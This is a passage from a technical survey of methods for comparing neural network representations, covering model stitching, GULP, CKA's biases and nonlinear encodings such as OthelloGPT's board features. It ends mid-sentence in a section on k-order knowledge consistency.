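Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) worked independently of Bansal and colleagues. Their paper, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compares two ways of fitting the stitching layer. In one, task-loss matching, they run inputs through the whole stitched network, measure how far its outputs are from either the correct labels or the receiver's own outputs, and use gradient descent to adjust the stitching layer until this error is low.

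Direct matching fits the stitching layer by the least-squares regression described in the previous section, with the activations of the receiver's own early layers as the target. The fit does not use the outputs. The only new step is to pass the predicted activations to the receiver's later layers and measure accuracy.

The previous section's example shows why a stitched network can perform badly even when the source fits the receiver's layer well. Suppose the receiver's layer stores (a, 0.1b) and its later layers classify inputs by the sign of b. A source that stores only a explains 99% of the variance in the receiver's layer, but the stitched network classifies only half the inputs correctly. If the source stores only b, the stitched network classifies every input correctly, even though the source explains just 1% of the variance.

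Csiszárik and colleagues tested both methods on three convolutional architectures, stitching together networks that differed only in their random initialization. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching gave nearly the receiver's full accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others. Direct matching also did clearly worse when they restricted the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Least squares then keeps the directions that explain the most variance, and these were not the ones that mattered most for the task.

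In task-loss matching, gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, so a stitch may fail because the stitching layer was poorly fitted. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best stitching layer could achieve. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started from the direct-matching solution.

They also tracked the similarity between the converted activations and the receiver's own during task-loss training. As the stitched network improved, both R² and CKA fell. R² had to fall because training began at the map with the highest possible R², but this doesn't explain the fall in CKA. They then stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. For comparison, separately trained networks of the same type averaged a CKA of 0.92 after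 ordinary stitching. So a stitched network can perform well on activations that differ considerably from the receiver's own.

### Stitching layers that should not match

Both groups in 2021 stitched corresponding layers, such as the third layer of one network to the third layer of another. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and, for all 256 ordered pairs, used task-loss matching to stitch every block of the source to every block of the receiver. A source layer stitched with high accuracy to almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even when the two were far apart. They had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitches from early source layers into late receiver layers often did not work.

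Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may retain enough information about the image, or at least about its class, to supply what an early layer of the receiver would have. Alternatively, the stitching layer may produce activations that are very different from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer. They tested the second explanation by measuring the distance between the converted activations and the receiver's own, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to decide between the two.

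Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence for it in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and applied the layer-identification test of Kornblith and colleagues. They also ran an easier version within a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have 8 blocks each, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have 12.

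| Method | Within a ResNet | Between ResNets | Within a transformer | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.75 | 35.28 | 24.17 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 66.39 | 100 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 92.50 | 100 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 96.11 | 100 | 34.81 |
| Procrustes | 100 | 19.17 | 100 | 18.33 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 12.50 | 100 | 8.33 |

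Direct matching has two rows because there are two ways to score it. The 92.50% is based on the remaining distance between the converted activations and the receiver's own, which doesn't require running the receiver's later layers. When scored by the stitched network's accuracy, direct matching found the corresponding layer 66.39% of the time, still well ahead of task-loss stitching. No method did well between transformers, so the low figure for task-loss stitching there is weaker evidence against it.

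The failures within a single network are harder to excuse. When a layer is stitched to itself, the stitching layer can simply be the identity map, and Balogh and Jelasity started training from there. Training on the task loss then moved the stitching layer away from the identity, and in more than a third of the ResNet cases some other layer scored higher than the layer itself. Some of these cases may have been near-ties, because most pairs of layers stitched with close to full accuracy, but a score that is almost the same for every pair is not much use as a measure of similarity.

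### Activations the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that the receiver's own early layers produce. This could happen in the example of a and b, where the receiver's later layers use only the sign of b and its early layers always give b a size of 0.1. The usual training loss for classifiers keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, so a stitching layer can lower the loss by making b ten or a hundred times larger. This takes the activations far outside their normal range without changing any answer.

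To test this, they trained a separate detector network for each layer, first to classify images from the receiver's ordinary activations at that layer. They then trained it further on activations from an unrelated set of images, so that its energy score would separate ordinary activations from unusual ones. The energy is −log Σ exp(z_c), where z_c is the detector's output for class c. They then ran ordinary CIFAR-10 images through the stitched networks and gave the converted activations to the detector. Since the images were ordinary, anything unusual in the activations had to come from stitching.

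The detector scored 0.5 if it could not tell converted activations from the receiver's own, and 1 if it could tell them apart perfectly. With task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. With direct matching, only stitches with low accuracy had unusual activations.

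This weakens the case that two networks have the same representations if a task-loss stitch between them succeeds. Bansal and colleagues' results still show that the receiver's later layers can extract the right answers from the source's activations after an affine conversion, but the converted activations may differ from what the receiver's own layers would have computed, particularly in later layers and in vision transformers. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar, because layers that fail this lenient test are unlikely to pass a stricter one. They studied only image classifiers and do not know how general the problem is.

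### What the source network ignores

Direct matching keeps the activations normal, but it can still make two networks look alike when they rely on different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) reported that networks trained to use different cues, such as colour, could be stitched together successfully. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found that this happens with both direct matching and task-loss matching.

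They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. On ordinary images without the pixel, this network did only slightly better than chance. They then stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 network, using images with the pixel to fit and test the stitching layer. In the deep layers, every method gave a high similarity score. One network had recognised the pixel and the other the object, but by that depth the class was easy to read from both networks' activations.

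Their method, invariance-aware stitching, adds a backward check, which asks whether the two networks also ignore the same differences between inputs. It has three steps:

1. For each training image, start with random noise and adjust it until the source's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for the original image.
2. Run the receiver on these artificial images and fit the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's activations or outputs.
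3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the source relies on the pixel, an artificial image that matches a photograph of a cat in the source's activations may be little more than noise with the right pixel. The receiver, run by itself on that image, would not give the outputs it gives for a cat. The stitching layer therefore learns to convert the source's "cat" activations into something else, and the stitched network fails on real cats. If the two networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds similarly to the artificial image and the photograph, and the stitch still works.

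Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how closely the stitched network's predicted probabilities agreed with the receiver's on each image. With the backward check, agreement for the pixel network quickly fell to chance at deeper layers. It fell less for a source that had learned most of its features without labels, and least for one that differed from the receiver only in its random initialization. When they fitted the stitching layer to the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, the artificial images worked about as well as real ones. The images still carried the class information that the source used, so poor image quality does not explain the drop.

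The check also helps with cues that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted a stitching layer between a source trained on ten ImageNet classes and a receiver trained on CIFAR-10, using images with coloured pixels that were new to both. In ordinary stitching, the layer learned to use the pixels. With artificial images, this effect was much smaller and often close to zero.

In another experiment, they stitched ordinary networks to robust ones, which had been trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Balogh and Jelasity had reported earlier that the two kinds were functionally similar, but the backward check revealed differences between them. Pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other combination.

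The best way to fit the layer for use with the check depends on the architecture. Matching outputs generally gave the highest agreement between transformers but also allowed more use of the new pixels. Direct matching was stricter and sometimes showed little similarity. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for deciding which setting is right. Their main evidence is that the scores agree with expectations when the networks clearly use different information.

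### Linear probes as comparisons

The result of stitching depends on how the receiving network uses the activations. Linear probing avoids this by training a new linear readout on each layer for a chosen task, such as predicting whether an image shows an animal. Researchers usually compare the probes' accuracy, but two probes can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Checking whether they give the same prediction for each input is a stricter comparison.

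Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, extend this comparison from one task to all tasks of a given size. For each task they fit a ridge regression to each representation, with λ setting the penalty on large weights. The GULP distance is the largest disagreement between the two sets of predictions:

d_λ = max over tasks of √(mean over inputs of (prediction 1 − prediction 2)²).

The tasks' target values must have a mean square of at most 1 so that the maximum is finite. Boix-Adserà and colleagues first centre both representations and scale them to the same total variance.

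In the example, one network stores (a, b) and the other stores (a, 0.1b). With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the readouts trained to predict a output 0.98a and 0.99a. Those trained to predict b output 0.98b and 0.50b, because the second would need a large weight to recover b fully, and the penalty discourages large weights. The GULP distance is about 0.48. With λ = 0, both networks' readouts recover a and b exactly, and the distance is zero.

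Boix-Adserà and colleagues compute the distance by adding up the squared disagreements over a complete set of uncorrelated tasks. The result is an upper bound on the worst case, though in this example the two are almost equal. For any λ above zero, the distance is zero only if the representations differ by no more than a rotation, an overall scale and an offset. Like the ridge-penalised CCA of the previous section, GULP moves from CCA towards CKA as λ grows.

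The GULP paper tested the measure on 37 networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers gave 5,000 images random numbers as targets, trained readouts on every network to predict them, and measured how much the predictions differed between networks on new images. For each penalty λ they tried, GULP with the same λ predicted the ranking of these differences better than CCA, PWCCA or CKA. In preliminary tests with logistic regression, a standard way to predict classes, GULP did not predict how much the readouts would differ.

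Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA and CCA also measure agreement between readouts. For a target z, with one number per input, they train the best readout on each network and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. The average over random targets is

tr(K_X K_Y), where K_X = X G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ / N,

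and K_Y has the same form. G(X) determines what the readout is penalised for. If the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, the normalised average is linear CKA. If it applies only to the size of the predictions, the result is the mean squared CCA correlation. GULP penalises both and measures the distance between the predictions instead of their inner product.

This makes the CKA of 0.71 in the example more concrete. Under CKA's penalty, a readout fitted to a outputs a in both networks, but a readout fitted to b outputs b in the first network and only 0.01b in the second. The agreement is 1 + 0.01, and dividing by the sizes of the two sets of predictions, √2 and √1.0001, gives 0.71.

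The average is over random targets, where the target for one input is unrelated to the target for any other. In real tasks, similar images usually have the same label. Two networks with a modest CKA can therefore agree closely on the tasks people care about, and two with a high CKA can disagree on one important task. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed set of targets when the purpose of the comparison is known. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance, computed after a suitable normalisation, guarantees that the readouts agree closely on average. Close average agreement guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the differences between the representations are confined to a few dimensions.

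### Choosing between stitching, probes and indices

Stitching and probes can discard features that don't matter for the task. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 random-noise units to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can give those units zero weight. The stitching penalty is also easier to interpret than an index, since a 3-point penalty is a 3-point loss of accuracy, while the practical difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is unclear. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, as when early layers trained on more data improved the receiver, whereas a symmetric index can show only that they differ.

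Stitching can also detect some changes that CKA ignores. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's grid leaves CKA unchanged because it is a rotation of the flattened activations. But the shuffle destroys the spatial arrangement that the receiver's later layers depend on, and a stitching layer that acts on each position separately cannot restore it.

An early layer may represent the shapes that make up a cat without allowing a linear probe to recognise the cat, so its probe accuracy is low even in a good network. Stitching can test early layers too, because it uses the receiver's later layers, which are nonlinear. An advantage of probes is that a researcher can choose a task neither network was trained for.

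Stitching's dependence on a task is also a weakness. A receiver that only separates animals from objects could work just as well with a source that no longer distinguishes cats from dogs, and the stitched accuracy would not reveal the loss. An index compares everything that varies in the two layers, including information irrelevant to the task, though CKA gives little weight to features that vary little. Indices also require no labels or training, whereas Balogh and Jelasity had to compute 22,880 stitching layers for the comparisons in the table above.

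They argue that direct matching, scored by stitched accuracy, combines some of the strengths of both approaches. The first test removed directions from a layer and checked whether each score fell as the accuracy of a linear probe fell. The second compared layers across networks with different random initializations. Across three datasets and two architectures, the rank correlation between stitched accuracy and differences in probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. The correlations for linear CKA varied more in the first test (0.63 to 0.90), and those for PWCCA varied more in the second (0.42 to 0.91).

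An index can also help a researcher decide which stitches to try. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures, can bound a stitched network's error on new data. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* predicts CKA, GULP and the disagreement between linear readouts from the networks' weights alone. The predicted scores identified useful places to stitch, even though the predictor was not trained on stitching results.

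## What do linear comparisons miss?

A linear map can convert (a, b) into (a, 0.1b) and back, but it cannot undo every change that preserves the information. Suppose network A stores (a, b) and network B stores (a, ab), where a and b are each +1 or −1 and four inputs cover all the combinations, as before. Each representation determines the other exactly, because multiplying ab by a gives b. Over the four inputs, however, ab is uncorrelated with both a and b, so XᵀY has only one nonzero entry, the 4 that comes from a. The linear scores are all 0.5:

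- Linear regression reproduces a but none of ab, so it explains half of B's variance. In the other direction it explains half of A's.
- The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.
- Linear CKA is 16 / (5.657 × 5.657), and the normalised Procrustes score is 4 / 8.

Both networks place the four inputs at the corners of the same square, but in B the two inputs with a = −1 have traded places. A linear map can turn, stretch or flatten the square, but it cannot swap two corners while leaving the other two where they are. A map with one layer of ReLUs can, because

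ab = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 2.

The absolute values |a + b| and |a − b| are 2 and 0 if the signs agree, and 0 and 2 if they differ. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), the map needs four hidden units, which apply ReLU to a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a. The same units also supply a, which is half the sum of a + b and a − b, so the map reproduces all of B. The same map also converts B back into A, since b is the product of a and ab.

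Kernel CKA does not solve the problem. With σ at 0.4 times the median distance, RBF CKA gives A and B a score of 0.998, but only because the kernel similarity between any two of the four inputs is close to zero. Any other placement of the four inputs on the corners would score at least as high.

Some nonlinear maps work in only one direction. Suppose one network stores a number u that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and another stores |u|. Two ReLUs can compute |u| from u, but no map can recover the sign of u from |u|, because u and −u have the same absolute value. The linear scores are 0 in both directions because u and |u| are uncorrelated.

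### Three gaps

The table compares these two pairs of networks with two others. The sign c is unrelated to a and b.

| First network | Second network | Linear R², first to second / second to first | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Best R² of any map, first to second / second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (a, ab) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| (a, b) | (a, c) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
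| (a, b) | a | 1 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 / 0.5 |
| u | absolute value of u | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 |

Networks storing (a, ab) and (a, c) have identical linear scores when compared with (a, b), even though (a, ab) contains all the information in (a, b) and (a, c) contains none about b. Linear scores treat nonlinear recoding as a difference, just as they do missing information.

A single number also doesn't show which features two networks share. All the scores of 0.5 would stay the same if the networks shared b instead of a. And a symmetric index cannot show that one network contains everything in another. The network that stores (a, b) contains everything in the network that stores only a, but their linear CKA is 0.71 in either order.

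Linear regression can help with shared features and containment. The prediction XB is the part of the second network's representation that a linear map can reproduce from the first, and the residual Y − XB is the rest. For (a, b) and (a, ab), the prediction contains a and the residual contains ab. Fitting maps in both directions reveals containment, as in the third row. Only the recoding problem requires a nonlinear map.

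### Othello and the choice of variables

Nonlinear recoding matters in practice only if trained networks differ in this way. Much interpretability research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported an apparent counterexample in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves in a game. The training data did not include the board, but nonlinear probes could recover the positions of the discs from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

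The original probes classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, nonlinear probes were 98.7% accurate and linear probes 74.8%, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most likely state. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were 99.6% accurate.

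They also showed that the network uses these directions. They added the appropriate direction to the activations to flip a disc's colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for an earlier editing method that used nonlinear probes and 2.72 with no edit.

Let a be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let b be +1 if a disc is black and −1 if it is white. The disc is "mine" exactly when ab is +1, so the black/white and mine/yours labels are related in the same way as (a, b) and (a, ab). OthelloGPT stores ab along a direction, so a linear probe can find ab but not b.

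Two networks can therefore both satisfy the linear representation hypothesis and still have no good linear map between them. This would happen if one represented black and white and the other represented "mine" and "yours". But networks trained on the same game may tend to learn the same variables. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned highly similar board features.

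### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for arithmetic with days. The paper calls the feature nonlinear only because it needs more than one dimension. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can transform it into another network's circle if the days are in the same order.

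The order of the days around the circle matters, though. If a second network placed each day at twice its angle in the first, Monday's neighbours would be Thursday and Friday. Either circle would be enough to identify the day perfectly, but every linear score between them would be 0.

Researchers dispute whether the circle represents anything between the days. Engels and colleagues reported that a phrase for an early or late time of day moved the representation towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.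 Activations from ordinary text also formed seven clusters, with few between them. A nonlinear map fitted to this feature would therefore have little data between the clusters, and its behaviour there would depend on the kind of map the researcher chose.

### Onion representations

The clearest example of nonlinear storage comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Networks with 48 or 64 units learned "onion representations", in which a symbol had the same direction at every position and its magnitude encoded the position.

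A single unit is enough to illustrate the idea. Let it store three signs as

h = t₁ + 0.4t₂ + 0.16t₃.

For the signs +, −, −, h is 0.44. The later terms are too small to change the sign of h, so t₁ must be +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so t₂ is −1. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so t₃ is also −1. The trained networks do something similar with vectors. They output the symbol with the largest magnitude, receive it back as input, remove it from the state and go on to the next.

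The 64-unit networks repeated 97% of sequences without error. From the state after the last symbol, a linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences and an ordinary nonlinear probe recovered 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%. In networks with 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered 99%, because these networks had room to give each position its own set of directions. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without feeding their outputs back to them, a linear probe recovered 89%, so small size alone does not explain the onion code.

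These results complicate comparisons between networks because an ordinary nonlinear map can miss information that a different kind of nonlinear map would recover. Linear regression can also wrongly suggest that one network has only part of the information in another. In the one-unit example, a linear map from (t₁, t₂, t₃) to h explains all the variance, but a linear map from h back to the three signs explains only a third. The third row of the table shows a similar pattern because one network really had lost a feature, but here h still determines all three signs.

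Onion representations suit tasks that use stored items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues found them only in small networks. They suspect transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this.

### How strong is the evidence?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider the evidence strong that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, citing the onion and circle results among others. They add that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they encode all their information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss some of the same cases but conclude that no nonlinearly stored variable is known to play a causal role in a pretrained large language model.

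The disagreement is partly about what counts as nonlinear. Geiger and colleagues accept that the onion code is nonlinear, but it comes from small networks trained on an artificial task. They describe the circles as linear features with several dimensions. Under their stricter definition of nonlinearity, the evidence that large language models store variables nonlinearly is weak. Even if every large model stored its variables linearly, linear maps could still fail between two models that use different variables, as in the Othello example.

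### Shifts, outliers and duplicated features

CKA also has weaknesses that do not come from its inability to detect nonlinear recoding. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with one centred representation and compare it with an altered copy. They leave a fraction ρ of the inputs, the set S, where they are and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

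ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √d.

Here x is the activation vector for one input, and d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, where λᵢ is the variance of the layer's i-th principal component. This ratio estimates how many directions the layer effectively uses.

In the square of inputs (a, b), suppose the two inputs with a = −1 stay in place and the other two move together, parallel to the b axis. Half the inputs stay, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1. The mean of S has squared length 1, the average squared length of the inputs is 2, and d is 2, so CKA falls from 1 towards √2/2, or 0.71, as the two inputs move farther. The line a = 0 still separates the two pairs by the same margin, so the same classifier for a works on both versions. Linear regression would still give a score of 1 here, so the problem is how CKA weights large differences.

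A single outlier can have a greater effect. Suppose two layers agree on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and use 25 directions equally. If the remaining input has activations of average size in one layer and lies extremely far from the centre in the other, CKA approaches 0.0005. Even at 45 times the typical distance, CKA is still about 0.65.

Outliers can also make layers look more alike. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. A nonlinear map scored by R² would have the same problem, because if one input accounts for most of the target's variance, the map can get a high R² by predicting that input well and the others badly.

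Duplicated features have a similar effect to shifts. If two networks store the same 100 features with equal variance, but the second has extra copies of one feature, linear CKA approaches 0.1 as the number of copies grows, while linear regression still scores 1 in both directions. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication alone can bring linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Superposition, in which several features share overlapping directions, can also distort standard alignment scores, according to *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026).

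Davari and colleagues went on to change CKA deliberately. They could make it high or low without substantially changing how the networks behaved.

### Do the scores track differences in performance?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue that a good index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to others. They first compared versions of the language model BERT trained from different random starts. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

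CKA did better on this test but failed another. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between models with different random starts. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components to reach that threshold, by which point the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached the threshold with about 85% deleted and probe accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

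They then measured the rank correlation of each index's distances with differences in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs of representations with larger differences in accuracy always had larger distances between them.

| What differed between the representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer of BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
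| Random start and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random start of an image network | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

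We should not expect any index to reach a correlation of 1, because networks can differ in ways that a single accuracy score does not measure. But the correlations in the last two rows were close to zero. Those in the third row were moderate, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences and measured accuracy on misleading ones. That result also means some differences between random starts matter, so an index that ignored them all would be wrong.

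Procrustes was the most consistent of the three across the language tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA misses important differences because the largest components dominate it. A nonlinear map scored by total explained variance could miss them for the same reason.

Later tests also found that CKA does not reliably predict accuracy. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.27 for a graph network, −0.06 for BERT and 0.36 for an image network between linear CKA and differences in accuracy. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, CKA and Procrustes did not change significantly when the researchers reorganised which units responded to similar inputs.

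### Small samples and wide layers

Plain CKA can be high even between random numbers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. If both have D columns and N rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ D / (D + N + 1).

With 1,000 inputs, two random layers score about 0.09 if they have 100 units each, 0.50 if they have 1,000 and 0.91 if they have 10,000. In a very wide random layer, different inputs are almost perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ are small relative to the diagonal ones. The two matrices then resemble each other because both have large diagonals, which raises the score.

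The correction sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If k_ij is an off-diagonal entry of XXᵀ, its corrected value is

k_ij − (sum of row i + sum of column j) / (N − 2) + (sum of all entries) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)),

where the sums leave out the diagonal. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected matrices. For unrelated random matrices it is close to zero at any width.

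Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered plain CKA only slightly but reduced debiased CKA to zero. On the unshuffled scans, only debiased CKA showed the expected pattern, in which early visual areas of the brain resemble early layers of the network. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, plain CKA was the same before and after shuffling, while debiased CKA showed no similarity in either case.

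A more flexible map would make the small-sample problem worse unless researchers scored it on new inputs. A later section discusses Brbic Lab's further calibration for the effects of model width and depth.

### When categories dominate the score

How informative a similarity score is depends on which inputs the sample contains, as well as how many. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable with ten images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though a narrow RBF kernel needed more. But a stable score on such a varied set of images may mainly reflect how similarly the networks separate the categories.

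Suppose two networks both store whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, with a variance of 10. Each also stores ten details of individual images, with a variance of 1 each, and these details are unrelated between the networks. The networks share half their variance, so R² is 0.5. Linear CKA squares the variances, giving 100 / (100 + 10), or 0.91. If all the images showed animals, both scores would be 0.

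*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports this effect in trained vision networks. When the images covered many categories, CKA mostly measured whether the networks could tell the categories apart. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures. Breeds are also categories, so this removes the broad distinctions but probably not every effect of classification training.

The work won both tracks of a 2026 challenge run by the Re-Align workshop on representational alignment. One track asked entrants to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision networks would have the lowest average CKA. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains why unusual or highly varied images were a poor choice. Images of dogs, cars and furniture create blocks of similar entries in XXᵀ, and these blocks remain after centring. Since all the networks can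 recognise these categories, their blocks are similar and their CKA is high.

In the other track, the aim was to choose the networks with the highest average CKA. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026), the winning group consisted of small convolutional networks and scored 0.759, against a baseline of 0.556. The entrants had expected vision transformers to win. They suggest that small networks have little capacity beyond what the task requires, which pushes them towards similar solutions.

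If differences between categories account for most of the measured similarity, a high CKA on varied images may show only that networks have learned the same task. Those differences would also account for much of the R² of a nonlinear map fitted to the same images. To find out whether networks represent individual images alike, a researcher has to compare their representations of images within a category.

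## How does k-order knowledge consistency work?

Liang and colleagues designed a nonlinear map to allow for nonlinear recoding, such as (a, b) stored as (a, ab). The map separates its prediction into parts by the number of nonlinear steps each part went through. They start by distinguishing a layer's features, which are its output activations, from its knowledge, which is the set of visual concepts that the activations encode, such as the look of a bird's head. Two networks can have entirely different features and the same knowledge, as with the shuffled layer in the first section.

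Nobody has a list of the concepts in a layer, so the method needs something it can measure instead. Liang and colleagues assume that the features of networks A and B each have two parts:

x_A = x̂_A + ε_A and x_B = x̂_B + ε_B.

The same regions of an image trigger the consistent features x̂_A and x̂_B, and each can reconstruct the other. The inconsistent features ε_A and ε_B are independent of each other. In practice, the method relies only on reconstruction and does not identify concepts or check which image regions trigger them.

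It also does not fully test the assumption. A map from B to A estimates x̂_A, and a separate map from A to B estimates x̂_B, but neither fit shows that the two estimates can reconstruct each other. If A stores |u| and B stores u, as in the previous section, all of A's features count as consistent with B, although no map can recover u from |u|.

Liang and colleagues think no two networks have strictly the same knowledge, so they grade consistency by "fuzziness", the order k. The linear case, k = 0, is the strictest. With first-order consistency, k = 1, some of the target's activations have no direct counterpart in the source, and the map has to predict them through a nonlinear layer.

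### Building the map

Let x be the source layer's activations for one image and x* the target layer's, with both layers scaled as described in the first section. Choose K, the highest order to allow. The map g then has K + 1 blocks, numbered in reverse, so the computation starts at block K and ends at block 0:

1. Block K applies a linear map to the source, h_K = W_K x.
2. Divide each unit of h_K by its standard deviation over the images, then apply ReLU. Call the result r_K.
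3. Multiply r_K by a single number p_K, the gain, and add the source's activations again. The next block applies its own linear map to the sum, h_{K−1} = W_{K−1}(x + p_K r_K).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until block 0. Its output h₀ is g(x), the prediction of x*.

With K = 2, the whole map is

h₂ = W₂x, r₂ = ReLU(h₂/σ₂)

h₁ = W₁(x + p₂r₂), r₁ = ReLU(h₁/σ₁)

g(x) = W₀(x + p₁r₁),

where σ₁ and σ₂ hold the standard deviations of the units. The linear maps have no bias, meaning no constant offset. For convolutional layers, each one is a convolution.

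Step 3 adds r_K to x, so the two must have the same shape. Every hidden block therefore has as many units as the source layer, and only W₀ can change the number of units to match the target. Because the raw input enters at every block, g contains one path with no ReLU layers, one with a single ReLU layer, and so on up to K. Liang and colleagues call these paths branches.

The paper's code, which nexuslrf published on GitHub as *Knowledge Consistency*, uses three branches (K = 2). It stores the chosen layer's activations for all the training images, then trains g for 1,000 passes through them while the learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The two networks stay fixed, and the fit uses no labels.

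### The penalty on the gains

Gradient descent adjusts the linear maps and the gains to minimise

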